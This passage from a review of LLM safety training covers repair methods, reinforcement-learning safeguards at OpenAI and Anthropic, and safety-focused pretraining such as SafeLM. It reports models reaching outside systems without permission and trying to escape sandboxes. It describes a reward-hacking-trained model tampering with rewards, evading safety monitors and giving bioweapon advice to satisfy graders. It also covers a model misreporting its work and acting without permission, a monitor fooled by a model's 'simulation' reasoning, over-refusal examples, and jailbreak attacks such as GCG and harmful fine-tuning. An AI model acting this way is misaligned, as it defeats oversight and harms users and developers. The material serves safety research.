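The first term is the minimum change needed to answer safely. If only 20% of the model's answers pass, it is about 1.6. The second term is zero only when $q$ equals $p^+$. Training on a teacher's answers usually increases the second term, so filtering the model's own answers changes the model least. The added instruction weakens this advantage slightly, because a refusal the model writes when told to refuse may differ from one it would have written unprompted. But without the instruction, a model that nearly always complies would produce few refusals to learn from.

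In the earlier table, ThinkSafe cut harmful responses on all three tests for both models. Over-refusal rose by less than one point for the 1.7B model and by 1.2 points for the 0.6B model, and reasoning scores fell by at most a point for both. This is the best balance in the table, though the 0.6B model still gave harmful answers to 40.4% of HarmBench requests. Lee, Park and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe on the 0.6B model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. ThinkSafe was safer, reasoned about as well, and took about a seventh of the training time.

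### Repair without gradients

*Evaluation and Restoration* tried a quite different repair on VibeThinker-3B, a small model that is very good at mathematics. Its method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, which search for better weights by trial and error. In each round, the researchers made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to each copy's weights and scored its answers to ten requests. They then moved the weights towards the noise that had scored well:

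$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\hat g_t - \eta\lambda(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the sum of the noise, weighted by score, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The last term pulls the weights back towards $\theta_0$. With the settings used, it removes 0.5% of the accumulated change each round. After 150 rounds, less than half of the first round's change would remain unless later rounds reinforced it.

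A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For harmful requests, the final answer counted for 75% of the reward and the reasoning trace for 25%. The model being trained also received a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests, so it produced more safe answers to reward. The researchers removed this prompt for the tests. The training set had 30 requests, half of them harmless.

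| Model | Unsafe responses, trace included | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution without the pull back | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG lowered the unsafe rate to about that of Qwen2.5-3B (10.5%), the ordinary model that the researchers treat as VibeThinker's starting point. After ESPG, the model solved one fewer of the 200 mathematics problems. Oddly, the pull towards the original, less safe weights made the repair work better, perhaps by cancelling random drift while leaving the changes that kept earning reward. The comparison with GRPO is less informative, because GRPO used a different training set and far fewer sampled answers.

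The same judge scored both the training and the test, so the model could have learned that judge's preferences. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which was not used in training, also showed an improvement, from 38.5% to 19.0%, but the researchers warn that the two measurements may have used different settings. They ran the training only once, had already checked earlier versions of the method on the same test requests, and did not properly test for over-refusal. So far, ESPG is little more than a promising way to repair a small model with few resources.

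### Preference tuning and the order of stages

All these repairs use either example answers or rewards. Preference tuning has a more mixed record. Unsafe answers rose during OLMo 3's DPO, and safety DPO failed on Manacá-1B-Instruct-2. The released Manacá model relies on safety SFT.

Preference methods can improve safety when the starting model and the data suit them. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one safety dataset, its AIR-Bench score rose from 0.40 to 0.43 with SFT and to 0.55 with a preference method. Both methods lowered its GPQA score, from 59.5 to 53.5 with the preference method and to 51.8 with SFT. The staged preference training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suggests that the order of the preference pairs may matter too. A sensible developer would therefore use preference tuning to strengthen refusals that SFT had already taught, and check afterwards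 what the model writes on its own.

There is also a practical argument for finishing safety training before reinforcement learning begins, as OLMo 3 does. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model produces itself, so a model that already refuses harmful requests starts with safer answers to reinforce. If the rewards concern mathematics and code, they do little to discourage those refusals.

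The OLMo figures mostly fit the argument. Between the DPO and RL checkpoints, the unsafe rate fell in three of the four comparisons and rose by 0.9 points in the other. The general RL-Zero model had no safety stage before RL, and its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 39.0% to 55.7%. But that model also skipped ordinary instruction tuning and trained on a different mixture, so the missing safety data is only one possible reason. The final Instruct model was still twice as unsafe on AILuminate as its SFT checkpoint, so a model whose safety training survives RL may still need repair afterwards.

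A direct comparison of safety training before and after RL would need the same safety data in both positions, but no OLMo 3 checkpoint has that data moved to after RL. The published checkpoints make this experiment possible at 7 billion weights. It should include harmless requests, because the easiest way for a model to score higher on safety alone is to refuse more of everything.

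## Safety during reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic

The safety scores for open reasoning models such as OLMo 3 measure what a model writes in response to a request. OpenAI and Anthropic also train models to act. During RL, these models run code, use other software and may work on one task for hours, so they can do damage before any final safety stage begins.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models reached outside systems without permission in 2026, mostly during tests and at least once during training. Nearly everything known about how the companies responded comes from their own statements. Unlike the evidence from the open models, the evidence in this section concerns some of the largest models in use, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

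### Harm before the last stage

The argument that safety only has to survive the last stage doesn't cover harm during RL, because the model acts after every update to its weights. Suppose the model makes $N_t$ attempts at its tasks between one update and the next. Let $p_t$ be the chance that an attempt includes a harmful action, and $c_t$ the chance that such an action gets out of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the model works. The expected number of harmful actions that reach the outside world is

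$$H = \sum_t N_t\, p_t\, c_t$$

Safety training after the last update can't change any term in this sum. To reduce the sum, the developer has to make the model safer during the stage, which lowers $p_t$, or contain it better, which lowers $c_t$.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 10 million attempts, takes a harmful action in one of every 100,000, and runs in a sandbox that fails once in 100, so $H = 1$. A test of 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful actions by this model. Real volumes can be much larger. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, RL and other internal work, and found four serious incidents, all in cybersecurity tests. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, so the count depends on how well the scan and the review detect incidents.

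This argument applies once the model has tools, but not during pretraining, when the model predicts a fixed text and nobody carries out its predictions. Earlier safety training still matters because it affects how high $p_t$ is when RL starts.

A supporter of final-stage enforcement could reply that good containment is enough, because if $c_t$ is zero, $H$ is zero however badly the model behaves, and the developer can fix the behaviour at the end. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

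However, $c_t$ also depends on the model. After the July incident, OpenAI had AI agents look for weaknesses in the few services that still had limited internet connections. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. The developer also has to give the model wider access eventually, if only so that employees can use it.

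### Training that rewards cheating

RL can also make a model less safe by rewarding the wrong thing. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that has no honest solution. Seven fail and score 0, and one cheats and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above average and each honest one is 0.125 below. Training then makes cheating more likely and honest attempts less likely.

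MacDiarmid and colleagues studied misalignment from reward hacking in production RL in 2025. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate, later experiment. Researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model in 80 of the company's real RL environments (tasks and the programs that score them). Models had cheated in some of these environments during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest.

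The researchers then put the model into simulated situations, some based on the year's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its reward, to give advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader, and to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training and the public models Anthropic tested all behaved less badly.

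The comparison with the earlier version of the same model makes this fairly good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to other kinds of harmful behaviour. It doesn't show how much ordinary training contributes, because the researchers deliberately collected the faulty environments. Another language model simulated the results of every action, and the post gives no rates for the behaviours. Anthropic also says it doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of its own incidents.

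In its assessment of those incidents, Anthropic looked for the origin of biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its actions have real effects. It found examples in RL transcripts, but the behaviour didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause. Adding more alignment environments to RL, which reward good behaviour directly, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic's own measurements therefore provide some evidence that safety training within the RL stage works.

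Checking during the stage also makes mistakes easier to undo. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" during tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, changed the environments and lost three days of training. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it didn't detect reward hacking until late in training.

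By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Even then, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the automated warnings. Safety data added to the RL stage can't fully make up for faulty environments, because they keep rewarding the behaviour the safety data discourages.

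### What the companies paused

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability for severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, it requires them during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

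By then, both companies had interrupted some of their training. The dates and durations below come from the companies.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to production RL environments | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
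| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

Much of this time went into containment and monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had previously monitored its frontier RL runs but not every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If people can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert, they are expected to pause the run.

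OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. Unlike the safety tax in the earlier experiments, this one uses the developer's computing power and time and needn't reduce the model's ability.

The monitoring seems to help but is far from perfect. It flagged the September training incident within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But when Anthropic ran new after-the-fact monitors on its own incidents, they missed the worst one. The model's written reasoning treated its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor's assessment followed that reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour reliably.

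### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case for AI as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, applies the idea to an RL run, which comes before deployment.

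The guidelines ask for three kinds of evidence, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*:

- For alignment, the developer has to show that training won't reward cheating. AI agents and people both review the data, and the graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. The developer also tracks whether the model can tell when someone is testing it, with thresholds that block progress.
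- For containment, the developer attacks its own sandboxes using checkpoints from frontier training runs, then closes the gaps. It keeps records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, a live system has to catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines also call for recorded dissents, the ability to roll back a run, and approval from senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

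Showing in advance that a training run will be safe is harder than testing a finished model. A tester has the final weights $\theta_n$ and can try anything on them. Before the run, those weights don't exist, so the developer has to argue from earlier runs, earlier checkpoints and the design of the rewards that none of the coming checkpoints will do serious harm. Even a good argument of this kind leaves the final weights untested, so it is a check in addition to testing the finished model. The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal use or release.

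Under one of the guidelines, automated graders used for safety training in the RL stage shouldn't see the model's chain of thought. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions, and monitors that read the reasoning would then stop working. The evolutionary repair of VibeThinker-3B would break this rule, since its judge also scored the reasoning trace. Anthropic tries to follow the same rule but found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs.

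OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi doubts that even the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also thinks a blocked attempt at misconduct should count as an incident. This seems right, because the attempt is evidence about $p_t$, and the block only shows that $c_t$ was low that time.

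By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI calls research, internal use and release "stages", although they are levels of access, not periods of training with their own data.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI built a simulation in which models faced very hard security tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The company credits work at several points in training, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading in RL, but hasn't published results that separate their effects.

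In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

In this case, a check at the end kept the model from reaching the public, but it didn't change the weights. To get a safer model, OpenAI plans to return to the same base model and do more RL from there. In the notation used earlier, it is keeping an early $\theta_k$ and repeating some of the training that followed. That suggests the company thinks the base model is sound enough to build on, though it hasn't published evidence about which stage caused the regression. The decision to cancel also couldn't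 have prevented any harm the model did during training or internal testing.

A final check can also miss problems. Anthropic says that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In a simulation that Anthropic later built from one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited employee use of an internal model that works for very long periods revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and then restored limited access.

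### Outside checks and later proposals

Some independent evidence may come from agreements OpenAI signed in November with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models during training and internal use. Apollo will look at training checkpoints and data to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they won't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

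OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. The requirements for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the standards.

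The company would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly by other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious problem for a rule about training. RL could make a model much more dangerous without making it much better at predicting text, so the other tests would have to detect the added danger.

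InfoCom also reports that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic says it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

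## SafeLM: safety written into the pretraining text

OpenAI and Anthropic apply their RL safeguards near the end of training. A developer can also change the text a model learns from in pretraining. The toy model of partial reversal gave a reason to try this. If later stages undo part of a model's safety training, a safer base model has fewer dangerous behaviors that can return. Testing that prediction is expensive because it requires pretraining several models on different text and then fine-tuning them all, so the models in these experiments have at most 4 billion weights.

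### Marking good and bad sentences

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained very small models of 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They tried to steer each model away from one fault: offensive language, private details such as email addresses, or badly formatted Python code. Programs scored every sentence of the training text, or every line of code, and these scores stood in for the "human preferences" in the title.

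Their best method was conditional training. They put a marker meaning "good" before each sentence that scored above a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before every other sentence, then trained on all the text with the ordinary next-token loss. To generate text from the finished model, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

An ordinary model learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

$$\pi(x) = P(\text{good})\,\pi(x \mid \text{good}) + P(\text{bad})\,\pi(x \mid \text{bad})$$

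If 5% of a model's training sentences are bad, about 5% of what it writes will be bad too. Conditional training uses a marker to teach the model good and bad sentences separately, so a user can ask for only good ones. The model still learns grammar and facts from the bad sentences, which it couldn't do if the researchers had deleted them. But what it learned about writing bad sentences is still in the weights, and anyone who controls the input could start the model with the "bad" marker.

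Conditional training cut the average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the chance that a text is offensive, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier had scored the training text, so the model may partly have learned to produce offensive text that the classifier misses. The model did slightly better than an ordinary one on a reading test but worse on a coding test. Deleting the worst documents also worked well against all three faults (offensive language, private details and bad code), though for two of them it reduced capability more than any other method did. Lowering the probability of every token in a bad sentence worked very well against offensive language but poorly against the other two.

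Korbak and colleagues then tested adding the markers late, to ordinary models that were already 50% or 90% of the way through training. On private details, where a lower score is better, the model with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model that had them for the second half of training and 0.0023 for the one that had them for the last tenth. The gap was larger under attack. Another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out private details and improved them over ten rounds. It took all ten rounds for the model with markers throughout to do as badly as a late-trained model did after the first. Its score was still getting worse when the attack ended, so it was more robust than the late-trained model but still not safe.

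This was good early evidence for putting feedback into pretraining, but the models that got the markers late also got fewer of them, so timing and quantity changed together. Even the last tenth of training is a far larger share than developers normally give to fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the finished models on language tasks but measured only accuracy afterwards, so they didn't test whether the gain survives a later stage of training.

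### Rewriting the harmful part of the web

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeLM, a larger model built along these lines. SafeLM has 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens. It has the same design and most of the same training text as SmolLM2, a small open model.

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5, then used these ratings to choose and train cheaper classifiers. Two of them, a 7-billion-weight language model and a much smaller text classifier, rated the full collection, and each page got the higher of its two ratings. This rule is deliberately cautious, so some harmless pages get a high score. The choice of rater also matters a lot. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team tried and rejected for this job, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because of "potential radiation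 exposure", although the radiation was sunlight.

Pages rated 0 stayed as they were. For pages rated 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions that kept the information and explained why the subject was sensitive. These versions came in twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and totaled over 100 billion tokens. One original page was a photo archive's entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains the racism behind it. SafeLM therefore still learns that lynchings happened, whereas other projects leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining.

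A language model turned each page rated 4 or 5 into a refusal dialogue, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or jobs, such as a student and a teacher. They also had Llama turn these dialogues into short articles that teach the same moral lesson.

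The last ingredient is a tag, a special token that marks potentially unsafe content. The team inserted it at random into about one in every twenty positions in text that the classifiers had rated unsafe, and never into safe text.

### Steering with the tag

The tag resembles the "bad" marker of Korbak and colleagues, but SafeLM uses it differently when it writes. Ordinary beam search keeps the $k$ most probable unfinished answers, extends each by one token in several ways, and again keeps the best $k$. SafeBeam adds a check. For every extended answer $y$ it computes

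$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid y)$$

which is the probability that the next token would be the tag $\tau$. It throws away the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the $k$ most probable answers among the rest.

With $k = 2$, suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and tag probabilities of 4%, 0.3%, 3% and 0.1%. Ordinary beam search would keep the first and second candidates. SafeBeam keeps the second and fourth, which have the lowest tag probabilities. A tag probability of 4% is close to the maximum, because the tag filled about 5% of positions in harmful text and none in safe text. A model that had learned this perfectly would give the tag a probability of about 5% anywhere in a harmful passage.

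SafeBeam always discards half the candidates, regardless of how harmful they are. If all of them are harmful, it can only keep the ones that look least harmful. It also works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it, since anyone with the weights can go back to ordinary decoding.

### SafeLM before and after fine-tuning

To test the effect of the pretraining text, Maini and colleagues gave SafeLM and an ordinary model nearly the same instruction tuning. Both trained on general conversations and safety data, with refusals making up about a tenth of the mixture, and SafeLM also got some examples with the tag. They then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

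| Attack success rate | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning | near zero | near zero |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

After instruction tuning the two models looked equally safe, but the difference returned after the next stage, fine-tuning on mathematics. The toy model predicts this pattern. If instruction tuning brought the ASR to about zero, fine-tuning on mathematics undid a fraction $r$ of about 0.88 of the ordinary model's safety gain. With the same $r$ and SafeLM's base rate of 11%, the final rate should be about 9.7%, and the measured rate was 8.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the base models were tested on continuing the beginning of a harmful text, while the later tests used ordinary requests. Maini and colleagues also write that fine-tuning nearly quadrupled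 the ordinary model's ASR, which would put its starting point at about 10%, not near zero as assumed here.

The ordinary model's collapse is surprisingly large compared with that of Llama-2-7B, for which the measurements of Qi, Panda and colleagues gave an $r$ of only about 0.03 for school mathematics. The ordinary model here was a quarter of the size and had simpler safety training, and its fine-tuning may have used harsher settings. Whatever the cause, a developer whose model already keeps its refusals after harmless fine-tuning has less to gain from safety pretraining than these figures suggest.

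The researchers added the ingredients one at a time and repeated the mathematics test. Capability is the average over nine standard tests.

| Pretraining text | ASR after mathematics | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
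| With the tag | 8.4% | – |

Training only on harmless text made the model slightly less safe. The paper's explanation is that a model never trained on harmful text hasn't learned how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the difference is five points, and nobody seems to have repeated the pretraining to see how much the result varies.

Moral education brought the smallest gain by Maini and colleagues' numbers, although they say it brought the largest. It lowered the ASR by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals, 10.2 for the rewritten pages and 11.6 for the tag. Each figure depends on what was already in the mixture, and the moral lessons came after most of the others, so they might have lowered the ASR more if the team had added them first.

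The tag had to be introduced in pretraining. When the researchers pretrained a model on ordinary text and added the tag only in instruction tuning, the ASR after the mathematics stage was about 30%. This supports starting early, but the comparison is uneven because the model with early tags was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. The fairer comparison is with the model that had those three but no tag. Its ASR was 20.0%, so the tag's effect is still large.

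Two evaluations reached different conclusions about whether SafeLM refuses too much. Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining made the model, if anything, more helpful on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Li and colleagues tried 300 everyday requests and rated SafeLM helpful on 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model they had trained. SafeLM refused to help advertise a nappy, and it declined to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare because this would not be "culturally appropriate". SafeLM and the ordinary model had different instruction tuning, so the pretraining text may not have caused the difference.

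### When to start

SafeLM's training included safety data from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked whether that is necessary. The team overlaps heavily with SafeLM's and used the same design, model size (1.7 billion weights) and training length (600 billion tokens). Each model began on text rated safe and switched to the SafeLM mixture after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training. The 100% model never switched, so it read only safe text, with no rewritten pages, refusals or tags. It also differs from an ordinary model because it never saw the unfiltered web.

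The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning with safety data, and after one pass through GSM8K. They also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for text that breaks a model's refusals. The table gives the safest starting point in each case.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% to 60% | 0% |
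| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG attack | little difference | 20% to 60% |

With ordinary decoding, a model usually did best if it had first read a good deal of harmless text. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a stable grasp of language and the world before it can properly connect safety to them, and that safety data from the first token might teach shallow rules instead. They present this as a hypothesis, and the experiment does not test it.

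The advantage of an early start with SafeBeam is easier to explain. SafeBeam depends on accurate tag probabilities, and a model that has seen the tag throughout pretraining has had more practice at predicting it. Consistent with this account, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had the tag from the start. The GCG result fits less well, because SafeBeam worked better there with a later start.

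Timing made little difference to ability. The average score on standard capability tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and Sam and colleagues considered the earlier starts mildly better. With ordinary decoding, models that started at 0% or 20% were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, an early start led to a few more refusals, but more of the remaining answers were helpful.

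The design doesn't separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains on the SafeLM mixture for 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20% for 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more of the mixture didn't consistently make a model safer, so timing must matter as well. This doesn't quite follow, because quantity alone could produce the same pattern if safety data did harm beyond a certain amount. An experiment that separated the two would give every model the same 240 billion tokens at different points in training.

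Every schedule also kept the safety data going until the end of pretraining, so the study didn't test how well early safety lasts once the data stops. The results do suggest that a developer who uses ordinary decoding could leave safety data out of the first fifth of pretraining, and perhaps more, without losing safety.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, from January 2026, the researchers wrote that starting earlier generally makes models more robust. In the second version, from February, they concluded instead that the best time depends on how the model will generate its answers. Only the second conclusion matches the results. Anyone who cites the paper for the claim that earlier is better is probably relying on the first version.

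### Why safe text may not be enough

Li and colleagues object that SafeLM and similar projects concentrate on making the training text safe, even though a model can learn something dangerous from harmless text. They illustrate this with an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. A statement in it can run forwards, from a drug to its effect, or in reverse, from an outcome to a drug that causes it, and the outcome can be good or bad. Of the four combinations, only a reverse statement about a bad outcome counts as harmful, because it tells someone who wants to hurt another person which drug to use. The forward statement "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless because patients need to know about side effects.

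Even if every harmful statement is deleted, the model still reads that drug B leads to heart failure. It also reads many reverse statements about good outcomes, such as which drug lowers blood pressure, and from these it learns to go from an outcome back to a drug. It can combine the two to work out which drug causes heart failure, though nobody taught it to answer that question.

The researchers pretrained models with 135 million weights on this world and taught all of them to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked each model by supplying the first word of its answer or by fine-tuning it on harmless reverse questions.

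| Pretraining text | ASR, first word supplied | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting did worse than deletion. A warning that drug B dangerously causes heart failure, for example, still contains the answer. The verdicts in the last row are the "Safe" and "Unsafe" labels described near the start. They did not reduce accuracy on harmless questions, which was 75.0%.

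This shows that safe text can teach unsafe behaviour, but not how often it does so in real pretraining. In the artificial world, the harmful skill is always one short step from the harmless ones, and the fine-tuning trained the model on exactly that step. Most dangerous skills in the real world require more than reversing a sentence, and SafeLM's rewritten pages are far more varied than a single warning template. In chemistry and computer security, though, harmful skills are close to harmless ones. Someone who knows why a mixture explodes, for example, knows something about how to make it explode.

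### Safety Reflection Pretraining

Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues proposed in June 2026, is meant to train a model to check its own output. The researchers used a small classifier with 0.6 billion weights to judge segments of the training text, and placed each verdict directly after the segment it judged. After an "Unsafe" verdict, they added the token that ends a document. A model trained on this text learns to write a passage, judge it, and stop if it judges the passage unsafe.

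SafeLM's tag can't do this because it is inserted at random and may even come before the harmful sentence. It applies to the whole passage rather than to a specific statement, so SafeLM needs SafeBeam to make full use of it. The verdicts work with ordinary decoding.

The main experiment used models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training data. The verdicts can be added to pretraining, SFT or both, so the experiment is one of the most direct tests available of which stage matters. All four models below had ordinary safety examples in their SFT data. The figures are the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

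| Where the verdicts were | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| SFT only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining and SFT | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection after SFT, and on one test the model did much worse. The verdicts had clearly worked before SFT. When given the beginning of a harmful text, the base model trained with verdicts continued it harmfully 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary base model. A single round of SFT without verdicts removed that advantage.

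SFT alone, however, produced more than four fifths of the total improvement on each test. Adding safety pretraining cut the remaining failures by two fifths to four fifths. That gain is worthwhile, but it supports including safety at both stages and gives little support for native safety, which would persist by itself.

By contrast, SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons roughly halved the ASR after training on mathematics, even though its instruction tuning was the same as the ordinary model's. This is probably because writing verdicts is a formatting habit, which a model loses when it trains on thousands of SFT examples without them. SafeLM's pretraining text teaches lessons about the world, which ordinary conversations don't contradict. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

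Including verdicts in pretraining seems to help mostly by making the model's verdicts more accurate. With verdicts at both stages, the model recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% when it learned them only in SFT, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison at four sizes from 135 million to 4 billion weights, and the models with verdicts at both stages were safest at every size. But the models that learned verdicts only in SFT became more accurate quickly as size increased. A gap remained at 4 billion weights, and it could be much smaller in a model a hundred times larger. If so, including verdicts in pretraining would help least in the largest models, where safety matters most.

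The habit lowered general knowledge scores only slightly, from 47.6 to 46.8, and the model gave helpful answers to 96.0% of everyday requests, slightly more than the ordinary model did. Spacing the verdicts further apart weakened the habit. In a model with 360 million weights, supplying a harmful opening worked 21% of the time with a verdict every hundred words and 39% of the time with one every three hundred.

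### Who controls the fine-tuning

The results after further fine-tuning depend on who runs it. Li and colleagues first assumed that the provider runs it for the customer, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The provider mixes about 30 of its own SFT examples into the customer's data. When the model is in use, the provider also starts every answer with the token that opens a verdict, so the model has to judge the request before it replies. The second column shows the results without either measure.

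| Customer's data | Provider in control | Customer in control |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful examples | 7.0% | 79.5% |

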